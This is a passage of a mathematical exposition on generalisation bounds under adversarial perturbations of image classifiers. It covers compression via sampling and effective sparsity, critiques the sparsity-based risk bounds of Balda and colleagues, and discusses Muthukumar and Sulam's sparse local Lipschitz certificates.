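A smaller ζ requires more pixels, which increases the square-root term. Balda and colleagues balance the two terms by setting ζ = ((1 + ε)²/(γ²m))^{1/3}, which gives a rate of m^(−1/3). For m = 50,000, γ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, each term is about 0.13, whereas a 1/√m rate with the same constants would give 0.05. Halving the bound takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the 1/√m rate.

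Arora and colleagues obtain the same rate for a similar method without an attacker, and that method does fail on some inputs. They limit the l2 norms of weights and inputs, and keep each weight w_i with probability proportional to w_i². A small weight is therefore rarely kept, but becomes very large when it is. As they note, the method always fails on some inputs if the inputs include every vector with a single non-zero coordinate.

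The slow rate of Balda and colleagues, by contrast, comes from Chebyshev's inequality. All weights that survive by chance have the same size, 1/K, so no single pixel can change the adversarial margin by more than (1 + ε)/K. Bernstein's inequality uses this limit as well as the variance. For γ ≤ 1, it bounds the failure probability by

$$2\exp\Big(-\frac{3K\gamma^2}{8(1+\varepsilon)^2}\Big).$$

On the order of ln(m)/γ² pixels are therefore enough to match all m training images at once. The bound has no extra term for failures, and its rate is 1/√m up to logarithmic factors.

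### Sampling that preserves the l1 norm

A variant of this selection, Maurey's method, preserves the l1 norm exactly. It draws k pixels independently, choosing pixel i with probability |w_i| each time. All weights start at zero, and each draw of pixel i adds 1/k to its weight if w_i is positive or subtracts 1/k if w_i is negative. For w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and k = 10, the draws might select the pixels five, two and three times, which gives ŵ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.3).

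Repeated draws of a pixel always have the same sign, so nothing cancels and ‖ŵ‖₁ = 1 for every outcome. The attack therefore lowers the margins of w and ŵ by exactly the same amount, ε. Only the inner products remain. For a fixed image x, ⟨ŵ, x⟩ is an average of k independent numbers between −1 and 1 with mean ⟨w, x⟩, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\langle\hat w,x\rangle-\langle w,x\rangle|>\gamma\,\big]\le2e^{-k\gamma^2/2}.$$

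If k exceeds 2 ln(2m)/γ², the probability of an error above γ on any of the m training images is below 1. At least one outcome ŵ therefore matches all of them. Each draw has at most 2d results, a pixel and a sign, so A needs at most (2d)^k members, and no rounding is necessary. The adversarial theorem gives

$$\tilde R(\hat w)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(w;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(2d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},\qquad k=\Big\lfloor\frac{2\ln(2m)}{\gamma^2}\Big\rfloor+1 .$$

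The complexity term is about √(ln(2m) ln(2d)/m)/γ, or 0.045/γ for CIFAR-10. It does not depend on ε, and it depends on d only through a logarithm. The bound for a linear classifier therefore has a rate of 1/√m without a sparsity assumption, although such an assumption may still lower the bound. The l1 norm is now the only property of the weights that matters, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that limiting the l1 norm removes the polynomial dependence on dimension.

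The same sampling also yields a bound for the original w. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard et al., 2021) uses it for boosting, where many simple classifiers vote with weights that sum to 1. The argument relies on the sampling error probably being small on any given input, in the training set or not. In the linear case, each pixel corresponds to one of these classifiers, and the attack just subtracts ε from every margin.

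We can adapt the argument by setting k = 8 ln(m)/γ². On any given image, the adversarial margin of ŵ then exceeds that of w by more than γ/2 with probability at most 1/m, and falls below it by more than γ/2 with probability at most 1/m. Using the errors of a random ŵ to bound those of w therefore adds at most 1/m on fresh data and at most 1/m on the training set. The complexity term for w is about 0.087/γ for CIFAR-10. The Rademacher bound for the same class gives 0.037/γ, so compression gives no better guarantee than the older method for linear classifiers.

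With more than two classes, the weights of different classes have to be sampled together. An attack reduces the margin between classes y and j by ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁. This norm is small when the two weight vectors are nearly equal, because their entries nearly cancel, but sampling the vectors separately destroys this cancellation. Sampling whole pixels, and keeping the weights of all classes on each sampled pixel, preserves it. The adversarial margin for any pair of classes is a sum over pixels, so the sample estimates it without bias. This requires on the order of M² ln(mK)/γ² pixels, where K is the number of classes and M is the sum over all pixels of the largest absolute weight any class gives that pixel. M can be up to K times the largest l1 norm of a single class's weight vector.

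### Why hidden layers are harder

The l1 norm of a linear classifier's weights determines the effect of the worst perturbation, but a hidden neuron's l1 norm does not, because the attacker chooses the perturbation to suit the whole network. For example, if two neurons have the same positive weights, spread evenly over 3,072 pixels, and the score is the difference between their outputs, then the score is zero for every image, with or without an attack. Compressing each neuron separately with 1,000 draws keeps both l1 norms at 1 and both outputs nearly right on the training images, but the compressed neurons mostly use different pixels. The l1 distance between their weights is about 1.5, so an attacker can move the score by about 1.5ε.

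A proof that compresses one neuron at a time therefore has to match the neuron on the entire box around each training image. The largest error over the box is

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\langle\hat w-w,\,x+\eta\rangle\big|=|\langle\hat w-w,x\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\hat w-w\|_1 .$$

ŵ must lie within l1 distance τ/ε of w to keep the attack's effect on the difference between their outputs below τ. Maurey's method does not achieve this when the weights are spread out. If w has weight 1/d on each of d pixels, k draws miss at least d − k of them, so ŵ is at l1 distance at least 2(1 − k/d) from w.

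No other finite set does much better. An l1 ball of radius s in d dimensions has s^d times the volume of the unit l1 ball, so balls of radius s around N points cover at most a fraction Ns^d of the unit ball. Covering all of it takes at least (1/s)^d points. For s = 1/2 and d = 3,072, the logarithm of this number is 2,129 for each neuron, so ln|A| ≈ 213,000 for 100 neurons. With m = 50,000, the complexity term is then about 1.5, which makes the bound vacuous. Since ln|A| grows in proportion to d, the bound grows like √d, as does the bound from counting weights.

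The obstacle depends on the size of τ relative to ε. If τ ≥ ε, the zero vector alone covers the ball. For a whole network whose layers each have a (1,∞)-norm of at most 1, an attack can lower the margin by at most 2ε. If γ > 2ε, it is therefore enough to match the ordinary margins to within γ − 2ε, and sampling works layer by layer because the inputs are fixed. This is another form of the direct argument from the Lipschitz constant, and it has the same weakness, because the training term counts every image with an adversarial margin below 2ε, whether or not an attack succeeds on it.

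Matching each neuron on the whole box is also more than the adversarial theorem requires. The later layers respond only to the outputs of the h first-layer neurons, so it is enough to reproduce the set of values that these neurons can jointly take under attack. Drawing whole pixels, as in the case of several classes, does this. For neurons with l1 norm at most 1, a number of pixels of order

$$\frac{M^2}{\tau^2}\Big(\ln(mh)+\varepsilon^2h\ln\frac{M}{\tau}\Big)$$

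reproduces the set to within τ for all training images, where M now sums the largest first-layer weight on each pixel. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the width of the set in each direction and covers the directions in h dimensions instead of d.

A compression bound for deep networks can therefore avoid a power of d, but it introduces factors of the width, and M itself can be as large as h. This gives no improvement for CIFAR-10. With 100 neurons and τ = 0.1, the method needs about 3,200 draws even if M is 1, which is more than the number of pixel values in an image.

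The volume argument applies to neurons with arbitrary weights in the l1 ball. Neurons that put nearly all their weight on a few pixels occupy a tiny part of that ball, and far fewer points can cover them.

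## Sparse weight matrices in place of input dimension

Balda and colleagues base their main theorem on neurons with nearly all their weight on a few inputs. Their bound replaces the input dimension d with a measure of how concentrated the weights are.

### Effective sparsity

Training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so the number of non-zero weights says little about how concentrated they are. Effective sparsity compares two norms instead:

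$$\bar s(w)=\frac{\|w\|_{1/2}}{\|w\|_1}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\sqrt{|w_k|}\big)^2}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

The numerator is called a quasi-norm because it violates the triangle inequality. Multiplying all weights by the same non-zero number leaves the ratio unchanged. If k weights are non-zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives s̄ ≤ k, with equality when those weights all have the same absolute value. A vector with one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.0001 has 100 non-zero entries but an effective sparsity of 3.9.

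A lemma that Balda and colleagues take from a textbook by Foucart and Rauhut links this ratio to compression. If we keep the s largest weights and set the others to zero, the l1 norm of the discarded part is at most

$$\frac{\|w\|_{1/2}}{4s}=\frac{\bar s}{4s}\,\|w\|_1 .$$

To prove the bound, let A be the sum of √|w_k| over the s kept weights and B the sum over the rest. No discarded weight is larger in absolute value than any kept one, so each discarded √|w_k| is at most A/s. The absolute values of the discarded weights therefore sum to at most AB/s. Since AB is at most (A + B)²/4 = ‖w‖_{1/2}/4, this sum is at most ‖w‖_{1/2}/(4s).

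The lemma is exact when we keep half of a set of equal weights, but its bound can be far too loose for other vectors. The table compares four vectors with d = 3,072. The third column gives the number of weights the lemma requires us to keep so that the discarded part is small enough to change no adversarial margin by more than 0.05. The last column gives the number actually needed to make the discarded part that small. Both columns assume l1 norm 1, pixels between 0 and 1, and ε = 8/255.

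| Weights | s̄ | Kept according to the lemma | Actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3,072 | all | 2,924 |
| Random Gaussian | about 2,600 | all | about 2,310 |
| Falling as 1/i | about 1,390 | all | about 2,020 |
| Falling as 1/i² | about 45 | 233 | 12 |

Random weights are nearly as spread out as equal ones. A decay of 1/i only halves the effective sparsity. For a decay of 1/i², the lemma keeps about 19 times as many weights as necessary. A bound that used the size of the discarded part directly would be tighter than one that uses s̄.

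### The bound for linear classifiers

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has weights w with l1 norm 1, and no pixel value exceeds 1 in absolute value. Replacing w by another vector ŵ changes the ordinary margin by at most ‖w − ŵ‖₁ and the attack's effect by at most ε‖w − ŵ‖₁, so the adversarial margin changes by at most (1 + ε)‖w − ŵ‖₁.

Balda and colleagues keep the s = s̄(1 + ε)/(2γ) largest weights, which uses up half of the permitted change γ. They then round each kept weight to the nearest multiple of γ/(s(1 + ε)), which uses up the other half. The rounded vectors form a finite set, and the compression theorem gives, with high probability,

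$$\tilde R(\hat w)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(w;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\tilde O\bigg(\sqrt{\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\,\bar s}{\gamma m}}\bigg).$$

If the l1 norm of the weights is not 1, γ has to be divided by that norm. Balda and colleagues stress that the attack raises the required number of examples only by a factor of 1 + ε, an increase of about 3% at ε = 8/255. This factor applies only to the complexity term, and an attack can also raise the training error.

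Truncation and rounding change the adversarial margin by at most γ on every possible image, so the bound extends to w itself. Compressing to an accuracy of γ/2 keeps the same training term and raises the complexity term by a factor of about √2.

The published proof undercounts the compressed classifiers. It counts the combinations of values that the s kept weights can take, but not the ways to choose which s of the d weights to keep. Including these choices adds about s ln(ed/s) to the logarithm of the count. For weights falling as 1/i², with γ = 0.1, ε = 8/255 and m = 50,000, this raises the complexity term from 0.14 to 0.17.

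We cannot avoid the resulting logarithm of d. Suppose every pixel is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the label. A classifier that uses a single pixel has s̄ = 1 and is wrong half the time on fresh images. But the best of 3,072 pixels and their negatives fits 50,000 training labels about 0.9 percentage points better than chance, and an attack with ε < 1 cannot change its predictions. If d grows while m stays fixed, some pixel eventually matches every training label. Balda and colleagues state their theorem up to logarithms, so it still holds as stated when the logarithm of d is included.

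### When sparsity helps a linear classifier

The l1 norm alone already gives a bound for linear classifiers without a power of d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its complexity term is (1 + ε)/(γ√m). The sparse bound is smaller only if

$$\bar s<\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

which is about 10 for γ = 0.1. The two ways of compressing a classifier explain this threshold. Truncation stores a number of weights proportional to s̄/γ, while random sampling of pixels needs on the order of 1/γ² draws for any weights.

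The threshold depends considerably on the constants. For γ = 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 values of d and m, the l1 Rademacher bound has a complexity term of 0.375. The corresponding term in the corrected sparse bound for the original classifier w is smaller if s̄ is under about 107, and is 0.24 when s̄ = 45. Effective sparsity can therefore improve the guarantee when the weights are strongly concentrated, but it is not needed to remove the power of d.

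### Compressing a weight matrix

For networks, Balda and colleagues measure errors in the (1,∞)-norm, the largest l1 norm among a weight matrix's columns (one column per neuron). This norm limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its inputs. If the activation function φ has slope at most 1, it also limits the effect of replacing the layer's weights:

$$ \|\phi(W^\top x)-\phi(\hat W^\top x)\|_\infty\le\|W-\hat W\|_{1,\infty}\|x\|_\infty .$$

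Neither limit contains the number of inputs or neurons.

A layer can be sparse because each neuron relies on few inputs or because few neurons have substantial weights. Effective joint sparsity measures the second kind, and is the sum of the columns' l1 norms divided by the largest of them. For example, a layer of four neurons whose columns have l1 norms 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an effective joint sparsity of 2.

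The compression algorithm takes a matrix W with (1,∞)-norm 1 and an accuracy τ. Let s̄₁ be an upper bound on the effective sparsity of each column, and s̄₂ the effective joint sparsity of the matrix.

1. Keep the 3s̄₂/τ columns with the largest l1 norms and set the others to zero. The columns' norms add up to at most s̄₂, so every deleted column has a norm of at most τ/3.
2. In each remaining column, keep the 3s̄₁/(4τ) largest entries. By the truncation lemma, this removes at most τ/3 from the column in l1 norm.
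3. Replace each remaining column by the nearest member of a finite cover, a set of vectors chosen so that one of them is always within l1 distance τ/3.

The three errors add up to at most τ. With s₁ entries in each of s₂ columns, the number of possible results has a logarithm of at most

$$s_2\ln\frac{e\,n_2}{s_2}+s_1s_2\Big(\ln\frac{e\,n_1}{s_1}+\ln\Big(1+\frac6\tau\Big)\Big)$$

for a matrix with n₁ rows and n₂ columns. This time the count includes the choice of columns and entries, so ln d appears through the first layer, where n₁ = d. Apart from logarithms, the count is proportional to s̄₁s̄₂/τ².

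Adding the deletion, truncation and rounding errors gives a looser bound than necessary, because the (1,∞)-norm depends only on the worst column and no column has all three errors. Deleted columns have only the deletion error, and kept columns have only the other two. We can therefore delete columns with norms up to τ and allow τ/2 each for truncation and rounding, which reduces the number of stored entries by a factor of 4.5.

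### From single layers to the whole network

Compression errors in one layer change the inputs to the next. The worst perturbation may differ between the original and compressed networks, so Balda and colleagues compare the original network on an image perturbed by η₁ with the compressed network on the same image perturbed by η₂. The two inputs can differ by up to 2ε in each pixel.

Suppose that every layer has (1,∞)-norm 1. This is no restriction for a ReLU network's predictions, since rescaling a layer only rescales the scores. Let e_j be the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs after layer j, and let τ_j be the accuracy to which layer j is compressed. The two limits for a single layer give

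$$e_0=2\varepsilon,\qquad e_j\le e_{j-1}+\tau_j\,(1+\varepsilon+e_{j-1}).$$

A margin is a difference of two scores, so e_L must be at most γ/2 to keep the change in the adversarial margin within γ. The different perturbations account for 2ε of this, which leaves γ/2 − 2ε for the L layers combined. This remainder is positive only if ε < γ/4.

Balda and colleagues allow each layer a share of the error in proportion to √(s̄₁s̄₂). Write s̄₁ʲ and s̄₂ʲ for the two sparsities of layer j. If ε < γ/4, then with high probability

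$$\tilde R(\hat f)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\tilde O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac Lm\Big(\frac{1+\gamma/2-\varepsilon}{\gamma/2-2\varepsilon}\Big)^2\Big(\sum_{j=1}^L\sqrt{\bar s_1^{\,j}\,\bar s_2^{\,j}}\Big)^2}\Bigg).$$

The numerator 1 + γ/2 − ε does not follow from the proof as written. The error e_{j−1} can be as large as γ/2, so the bound on the size of a compressed layer's inputs should be 1 + ε + γ/2. The theorem still holds if the cover contains only columns of l1 norm at most 1. The compressed network's inputs and hidden outputs are then at most 1 + ε in size, which is smaller than the printed numerator whenever ε < γ/4.

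The same theorem and condition appear in a doctoral thesis by Balda Cañizares (2019), *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations and Noisy Labels*. The thesis's table comparing the theorem with earlier bounds has γ where the theorem has γ/2, which changes the fraction from 13 to 3 at γ = 1 and ε = 0.2. The abstract of the conference version, *Adversarial Risk Bounds through Sparsity based Compression* (Balda, Koep and colleagues, 2020), again claims a bound that does not depend explicitly on the input dimension or the number of classes.

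If all layers are equally sparse, the complexity term grows like L^{3/2} rather than √L, because the sum contributes another factor of L. In this case, dividing the error evenly between layers gives the same bound as the rule used here, although Balda Cañizares argues that even division would put L² under the root instead of L. The best rule gives each layer a share of the error proportional to the cube root of s̄₁s̄₂, which replaces L(Σ√(s̄₁s̄₂))² by (Σ(s̄₁s̄₂)^{1/3})³. This is never larger, but it makes little difference when the layers have similar sparsity.

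### The bound for a small network

Balda and colleagues test the theorem on a network with 1,024 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 150 neurons, and ten classes. Take m = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, with γ = 1 and ε = 0.2. If all weights in a layer have the same size, s̄₁s̄₂ is the number of weights in that layer, and the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac3{60{,}000}}\cdot\frac{1.3}{0.1}\cdot\big(\sqrt{512{,}000}+\sqrt{75{,}000}+\sqrt{1{,}500}\big)\approx95 .$$

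If every s̄ is 10, each square root in the bracket is 10 and the result is about 2.8. Both values omit constants and logarithms, and both are vacuous.

For dense weights, the formula also gives a much larger complexity term than simply counting the weights. Rounding all 588,500 of the network's weights to the required accuracy, without deleting any, gives a term of 4.6, including constants and logarithms. The formula exceeds this because it puts no upper limit on the number of stored entries. For the first layer, it allows more than 13,000 entries per column, although each column has only 1,024.

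The sparse case is similar. The three layers share an error of only γ/2 − 2ε = 0.1, so the accuracy τ for each layer is about 0.028. With s̄₂ = 10, the algorithm keeps up to 1,080 columns, more than any layer has, so it deletes no neurons. It keeps 270 entries in each column of the first two layers. The full count gives a complexity term of 3.3, not far below the 4.6 for dense weights.

### Margins after rescaling

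Rescaling every layer to have a (1,∞)-norm of 1 does not change a ReLU network's predictions, but it divides all scores and margins by the product of the original norms. If three layers each have a norm of 5, a margin of 10 becomes 10/125 = 0.08. This bound therefore still depends, through γ, on the product of norms that appears explicitly in other bounds.

This product can be very large. ReLU networks are commonly initialised with Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, which gives each neuron an l1 norm of about 1.13√n. In the network with 1,024 inputs, typical norms in the three layers are 36, 25 and 14, and their product is about 12,600. Unless training shrinks these norms, a margin of 1 before rescaling gives a γ below 0.0001.

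Balda Cañizares acknowledges that γ can be at most twice the product of the norms, or 2 after rescaling, so the theorem can apply only when ε < 0.5. He considers this a mild restriction because inputs lie between −1 and 1.

For pixels between 0 and 1, the restriction is considerably tighter. Suppose that an image x of class a and an image x′ of class b both have adversarial margins above γ. An attacker can move each by ε towards the other, to z and z′, which are then at most 1 − 2ε apart in l-infinity distance (if ε < 1/2). The margins at these points satisfy

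$$2\gamma<\big(f_a(z)-f_b(z)\big)+\big(f_b(z')-f_a(z')\big)=\big(f_a(z)-f_a(z')\big)+\big(f_b(z')-f_b(z)\big)\le2(1-2\varepsilon).$$

The last step holds because no score of the rescaled network can change by more than the l-infinity distance between two inputs. Hence γ < 1 − 2ε. Since γ > 4ε is also required, ε must be below 1/6. For larger ε, the training term counts every image except possibly those of one class, so with ten classes of equal size it is at least 0.9.

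Common attacks on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, pass this test if the rescaled margins are above 0.125. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 fails, and so does the radius of 0.2 in the experiment by Balda and colleagues, if pixels lie between 0 and 1. If they lie between −1 and 1, the limit on ε is 1/3. For pixels between 0 and 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.2 can therefore be combined only if one accepts a training term near 1.

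The condition on ε has another consequence. After rescaling, an attack can lower any margin by at most 2ε, which is less than γ/2 under the condition. The direct argument from the Lipschitz constant then gives a bound with a training term no larger than that of the sparse theorem, if one applies the ordinary margin theorem at level γ − 2ε. It needs only a complexity bound for networks whose neurons have l1 norm at most 1. Each layer after the first at most doubles the complexity, so for a single score it is at most

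$$2^{L-1}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}m}.$$

This is 0.064 for three layers with d = 1,024 and m = 60,000. At γ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the complexity term in the resulting risk bound is 0.43 for a two-class network, without assuming sparsity. For ten classes it is 4.3, because the standard proof sums the complexities of the classes. So when there are few classes, an older argument gives a better guarantee for the original network wherever the sparse theorem applies.

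### Comparing networks at the same perturbation

The condition ε < γ/4 comes from comparing the networks at two different perturbed images, which is unnecessary. As in the covering bounds of Xiao and colleagues, one can evaluate both networks at the same image, using the worst perturbation for whichever network has the smaller adversarial margin. The adversarial margins then differ by no more than the networks' ordinary margins do at that image.

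The initial error e₀ is then 0 instead of 2ε, and the layers can share the full γ/2. Keeping the rest of the proof, with 1 + ε + γ/2 as the limit on a layer's inputs, replaces the fraction in the theorem by

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon+\gamma/2}{\gamma/2}.$$

At γ = 1 and ε = 0.2, this is 3.4 instead of 13. For s̄ = 10 in every layer, the formula's value falls from 2.8 to about 0.7. Requiring the compressed columns to have l1 norm at most 1 reduces the numerator to 1 + ε and the result to 0.5, and it removes the condition on ε.

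These values still omit constants and logarithms. A full count that includes them, and also divides the error within each layer more efficiently, gives 0.58. The same kind of count gives 3.3 for the original proof. The improved algorithm stores 36 entries in each of 72 columns of the first layer, so it now deletes most of the neurons.

The improvement gets smaller as the margin shrinks. For pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.2, the margin must be below 0.6. At γ = 0.5, the full count rises to 1.1, which is vacuous even if every s̄ is 10.

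Without the condition, the theorem also covers margins below 2ε, where the direct argument with the same training term no longer works. Sparsity could matter most here, because a proof that compresses one neuron at a time has to reproduce the neuron's response on the whole box of perturbations. But the numbers are also worst in this range. For the same network with ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.05, the full count gives 4.8 if every s̄ is 10 and 5.2 for dense weights. At this accuracy the algorithm keeps so many entries that sparsity hardly shortens the description.

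### How sparsity depends on dimension

The theorem has no explicit power of d, but s̄ can grow with d at a rate that depends on how quickly the sorted weights fall. The table gives this rate for weights proportional to i^{−a}, ignoring constants.

| Decay exponent a | Growth of s̄ with d |
|---|---|
| below 1 | d |
| 1 | d/ln d |
| between 1 and 2 | d^{2−a} |
| 2 | (ln d)² |
| above 2 | bounded |

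The polynomial dependence on d disappears only if the decay is 1/i² or faster. For a = 1.5, s̄ grows like √d, so the complexity term of the linear bound grows like d^{1/4}.

Higher resolution can increase s̄ even if the classifier's behaviour stays the same. Suppose we enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels by replacing each pixel with 49 copies, and divide its weight equally among them. A linear classifier's scores, adversarial margins and l1 norm all stay the same, but s̄ grows by a factor of 49, from 45 to about 2,200 for weights that originally fell as 1/i². Putting the whole weight on one copy would also preserve the scores and margins, but leave s̄ at 45.

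Adversarial margins therefore do not favour either of these classifiers during training. Effective sparsity measures how many numbers are needed to describe the weights, while the l1 norm measures how much an attack can reduce the margin.

Balda Cañizares studies a related case in which all images lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Projecting a linear classifier's weights onto that subspace leaves its scores on unaltered images unchanged. He proves that if the projection does not increase the effective sparsity, which in this argument is the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm, then the l1 norm does not grow and so the adversarial risk does not increase.

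He calls the condition "not very demanding", but it fails in the example of copied pixels. There, projection spreads a weight on one copy evenly over all 49, which multiplies his measure of sparsity by 7 without changing the robustness. Projection can also reduce robustness. If all images are multiples of (2, 1), the weights (1, 0) become (0.8, 0.4), which give the same scores but have an l1 norm of 1.2 instead of 1, so an attack lowers the margin by 20% more.

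In a network, effective joint sparsity can also grow with the width of a layer. If all h neurons have the same l1 norm, s̄₂ equals h. In the last layer each column corresponds to a class, so if the columns' norms are similar, s̄₂ is close to the number of classes K. The bound can therefore depend on K through s̄₂, despite the theorem's claimed independence of the number of classes, and the last layer's contribution can grow like √K.

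If all weights are equal, the first layer contributes √(dh), the square root of its number of weights. The theorem's bound then grows like √d, as does the covering bound of Xiao and colleagues with (1,∞)-limits, which depends directly on the number of weights. Balda and colleagues track both measures on MNIST to examine whether adversarial training produces weights sparse enough to avoid this growth.

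## Sparse activations and local stability

Effective sparsity describes a network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A ReLU network can also have sparse activations, meaning few of its neurons give a non-zero output on a particular image. A neuron is inactive if its linear score for that image is zero or negative, so different images leave different neurons inactive.

Sparse weights don't imply sparse activations, or the reverse. Gaussian random weights are nearly as spread out as weights can be, but without biases they leave about half the neurons inactive on any image. A neuron with one positive weight and the rest zero has the sparsest possible weights, but it is active on every image in which the corresponding pixel isn't black.

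Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, found that at most half the neurons in each layer of a network trained on MNIST were active on any test image. If a small perturbation cannot activate the inactive neurons, an analysis of the network near that image can leave them out. The resulting smaller network is often less sensitive to attack.

### Sparse local Lipschitzness

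Let h(x) be the outputs of a layer on an input x, and choose a number s of inactive neurons. The layer is sparse locally Lipschitz at x if there are a set I of s neurons, a radius r and a constant ℓ such that

$$\|x'-x\|_2\le r\ \Longrightarrow\ h_i(x')=0\ \text{ for all } i\in I\quad\text{and}\quad \|h(x')-h(x)\|_2\le \ell\,\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

For a ReLU layer, both r and ℓ are easy to compute. An inactive neuron with weights w_i and bias b_i stays inactive until the input has moved by at least |⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i|/‖w_i‖₂. The set I contains the s inactive neurons with the largest such distances, and r is the smallest of these s distances. ℓ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix without the neurons in I. Neurons outside I may switch on or off, so the smaller network need not be linear near x.

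Let A be the weight matrix of the last layer and ρ₀ the ordinary margin at x. For a network with one hidden layer, no perturbation of l2 norm below

$$\min\Big\{r,\ \frac{\rho_0}{2\,\|A\|_2\,\ell}\Big\}$$

changes the prediction. Within the first limit, the deleted neurons stay inactive. Within the second, the others cannot use up the margin.

For example, take a two-layer network with two pixels, four hidden neurons and the input x = (0.9, 0.4).

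| Hidden neuron | Weights | Bias | Linear score | Distance to activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | active |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.4 | active |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | 0 | −2.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The correct class's score is 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₃ and the other class's is 0.8h₂ + 0.6h₄, so the margin is 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.4 and ‖A‖₂ = 1. The full hidden layer stretches changes in the first pixel by √(1 + 9) and in the second by √(1 + 4), so its spectral norm is √10.

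| Deleted neurons | r | ℓ | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | 3.16 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.089 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Deleting neuron 3 improves the certificate by 41%. Deleting neuron 4 as well makes the remaining network much less sensitive, but neuron 4 is so close to activating that the guarantee holds only within a radius of 0.05. The smallest l2 perturbation that changes the prediction has length 0.21, so even the best of these certificates is conservative.

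In a deeper network, neurons that stay inactive in one layer also remove inputs from the next. If r_k and ℓ_k are the radius and constant of hidden layer k, the radius for all hidden layers together is the smallest value of r_k/(ℓ₁⋯ℓ_{k−1}), and the combined constant is the product of the ℓ_k. Muthukumar and Sulam's corollary for ReLU networks also divides r_k by ℓ_k, which is inconsistent with their own lemma and overstates the radius if ℓ_k is below 1.

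There are too many combinations of sparsity levels to try them all, so Muthukumar and Sulam test one candidate radius at a time. They go through the layers in order, delete every neuron that is certain to stay inactive, and check whether the margin suffices. They prove that if this test fails, no other choice of sparsity levels certifies that radius.

In their experiments on MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the reduced Lipschitz constant was typically two to three times smaller than the global one. For networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, they compared the certificates with those of FastLip and RecurJac, two earlier methods that bound a network's derivatives near each image. RecurJac gave the best certificates for ordinarily trained networks. When training included a penalty that made the weight vectors within each layer nearly orthogonal, the sparse method,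 which was also considerably faster, gave the best certificates on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN.

### The certificate under an l-infinity attack

The certificate covers l2 attacks. Converting it to l-infinity divides the radius by √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Muthukumar and Sulam point out that using the dual norm throughout avoids the conversion. The distance to activation is then |⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i|/‖w_i‖₁, and the (1,∞)-norm of the remaining neurons replaces the spectral norm. In the example, the direct calculation certifies an l-infinity radius of 0.071, compared with 0.063 after conversion.

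Even the direct version can guarantee inactivity for only a few neurons when their weights are spread across many pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 and a first layer with Gaussian random weights and no biases, about 16% of the neurons are certain to stay inactive under an l2 attack of radius 128/255. Under an l-infinity attack of radius 8/255, only 0.3% are certain to stay inactive, and the conversion through l2 would guarantee this for only 0.03%. These percentages can be higher for a trained first layer, particularly if its neurons rely on few pixels.

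Sparse activations alone do not remove the bound's dependence on the input dimension d. They reduce the number of active neurons, but the attacker can still change all d pixels, and each active first-layer neuron keeps all its weights, whose l1 norm can still grow like √d.

### The robust generalisation bound

Muthukumar and Sulam bound the generalisation gap by considering how many neurons stay inactive when an l2 attack changes the image by up to ε and the weights also change slightly. Their proof replaces the trained network with a nearby member of a finite cover of the weights, as in the proof of Xiao and colleagues. Sparsity limits how much this replacement changes the scores.

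Suppose that all images have l2 norm at most 1 and that the network has P weights and no biases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\tilde O\bigg(\sqrt{\frac{P+\ln(1/\delta)}m}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma m}\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_{2,\infty}\sqrt{1+\mu_l}\bigg),$$

where ρ_ε is the adversarial margin under the l2 attack. The norm ‖W_l‖_{2,∞} is the largest l2 norm of any neuron's weight vector. The number μ_l measures how similar the remaining neurons can be to one another. For each neuron, one adds up the absolute cosines between its weight vector and those of the others, and then takes the largest sum over all possible sets of remaining neurons. If every cosine is 0.05, the factor √(1 + μ_l) is 5.1 for 500 neurons but 2.4 for 100.

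The proof also needs m unlabelled images. It uses them with the training images to choose the sparsity levels, because the required number of inactive neurons must be stable on new images too.

Muthukumar and Sulam emphasise that ε appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/m, whereas earlier bounds had ε/√m. But this improvement comes from the fine cover of the weights and would remain without sparsity. The cover also introduces the term with P, which sparsity does not reduce. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten classes has 647,000 weights, so for m = 55,000 that term is about 3.4 before constants and logarithms. Muthukumar and Sulam acknowledge that the bound is vacuous when P is much larger than m, and conjecture that a different proof could avoid the problem.

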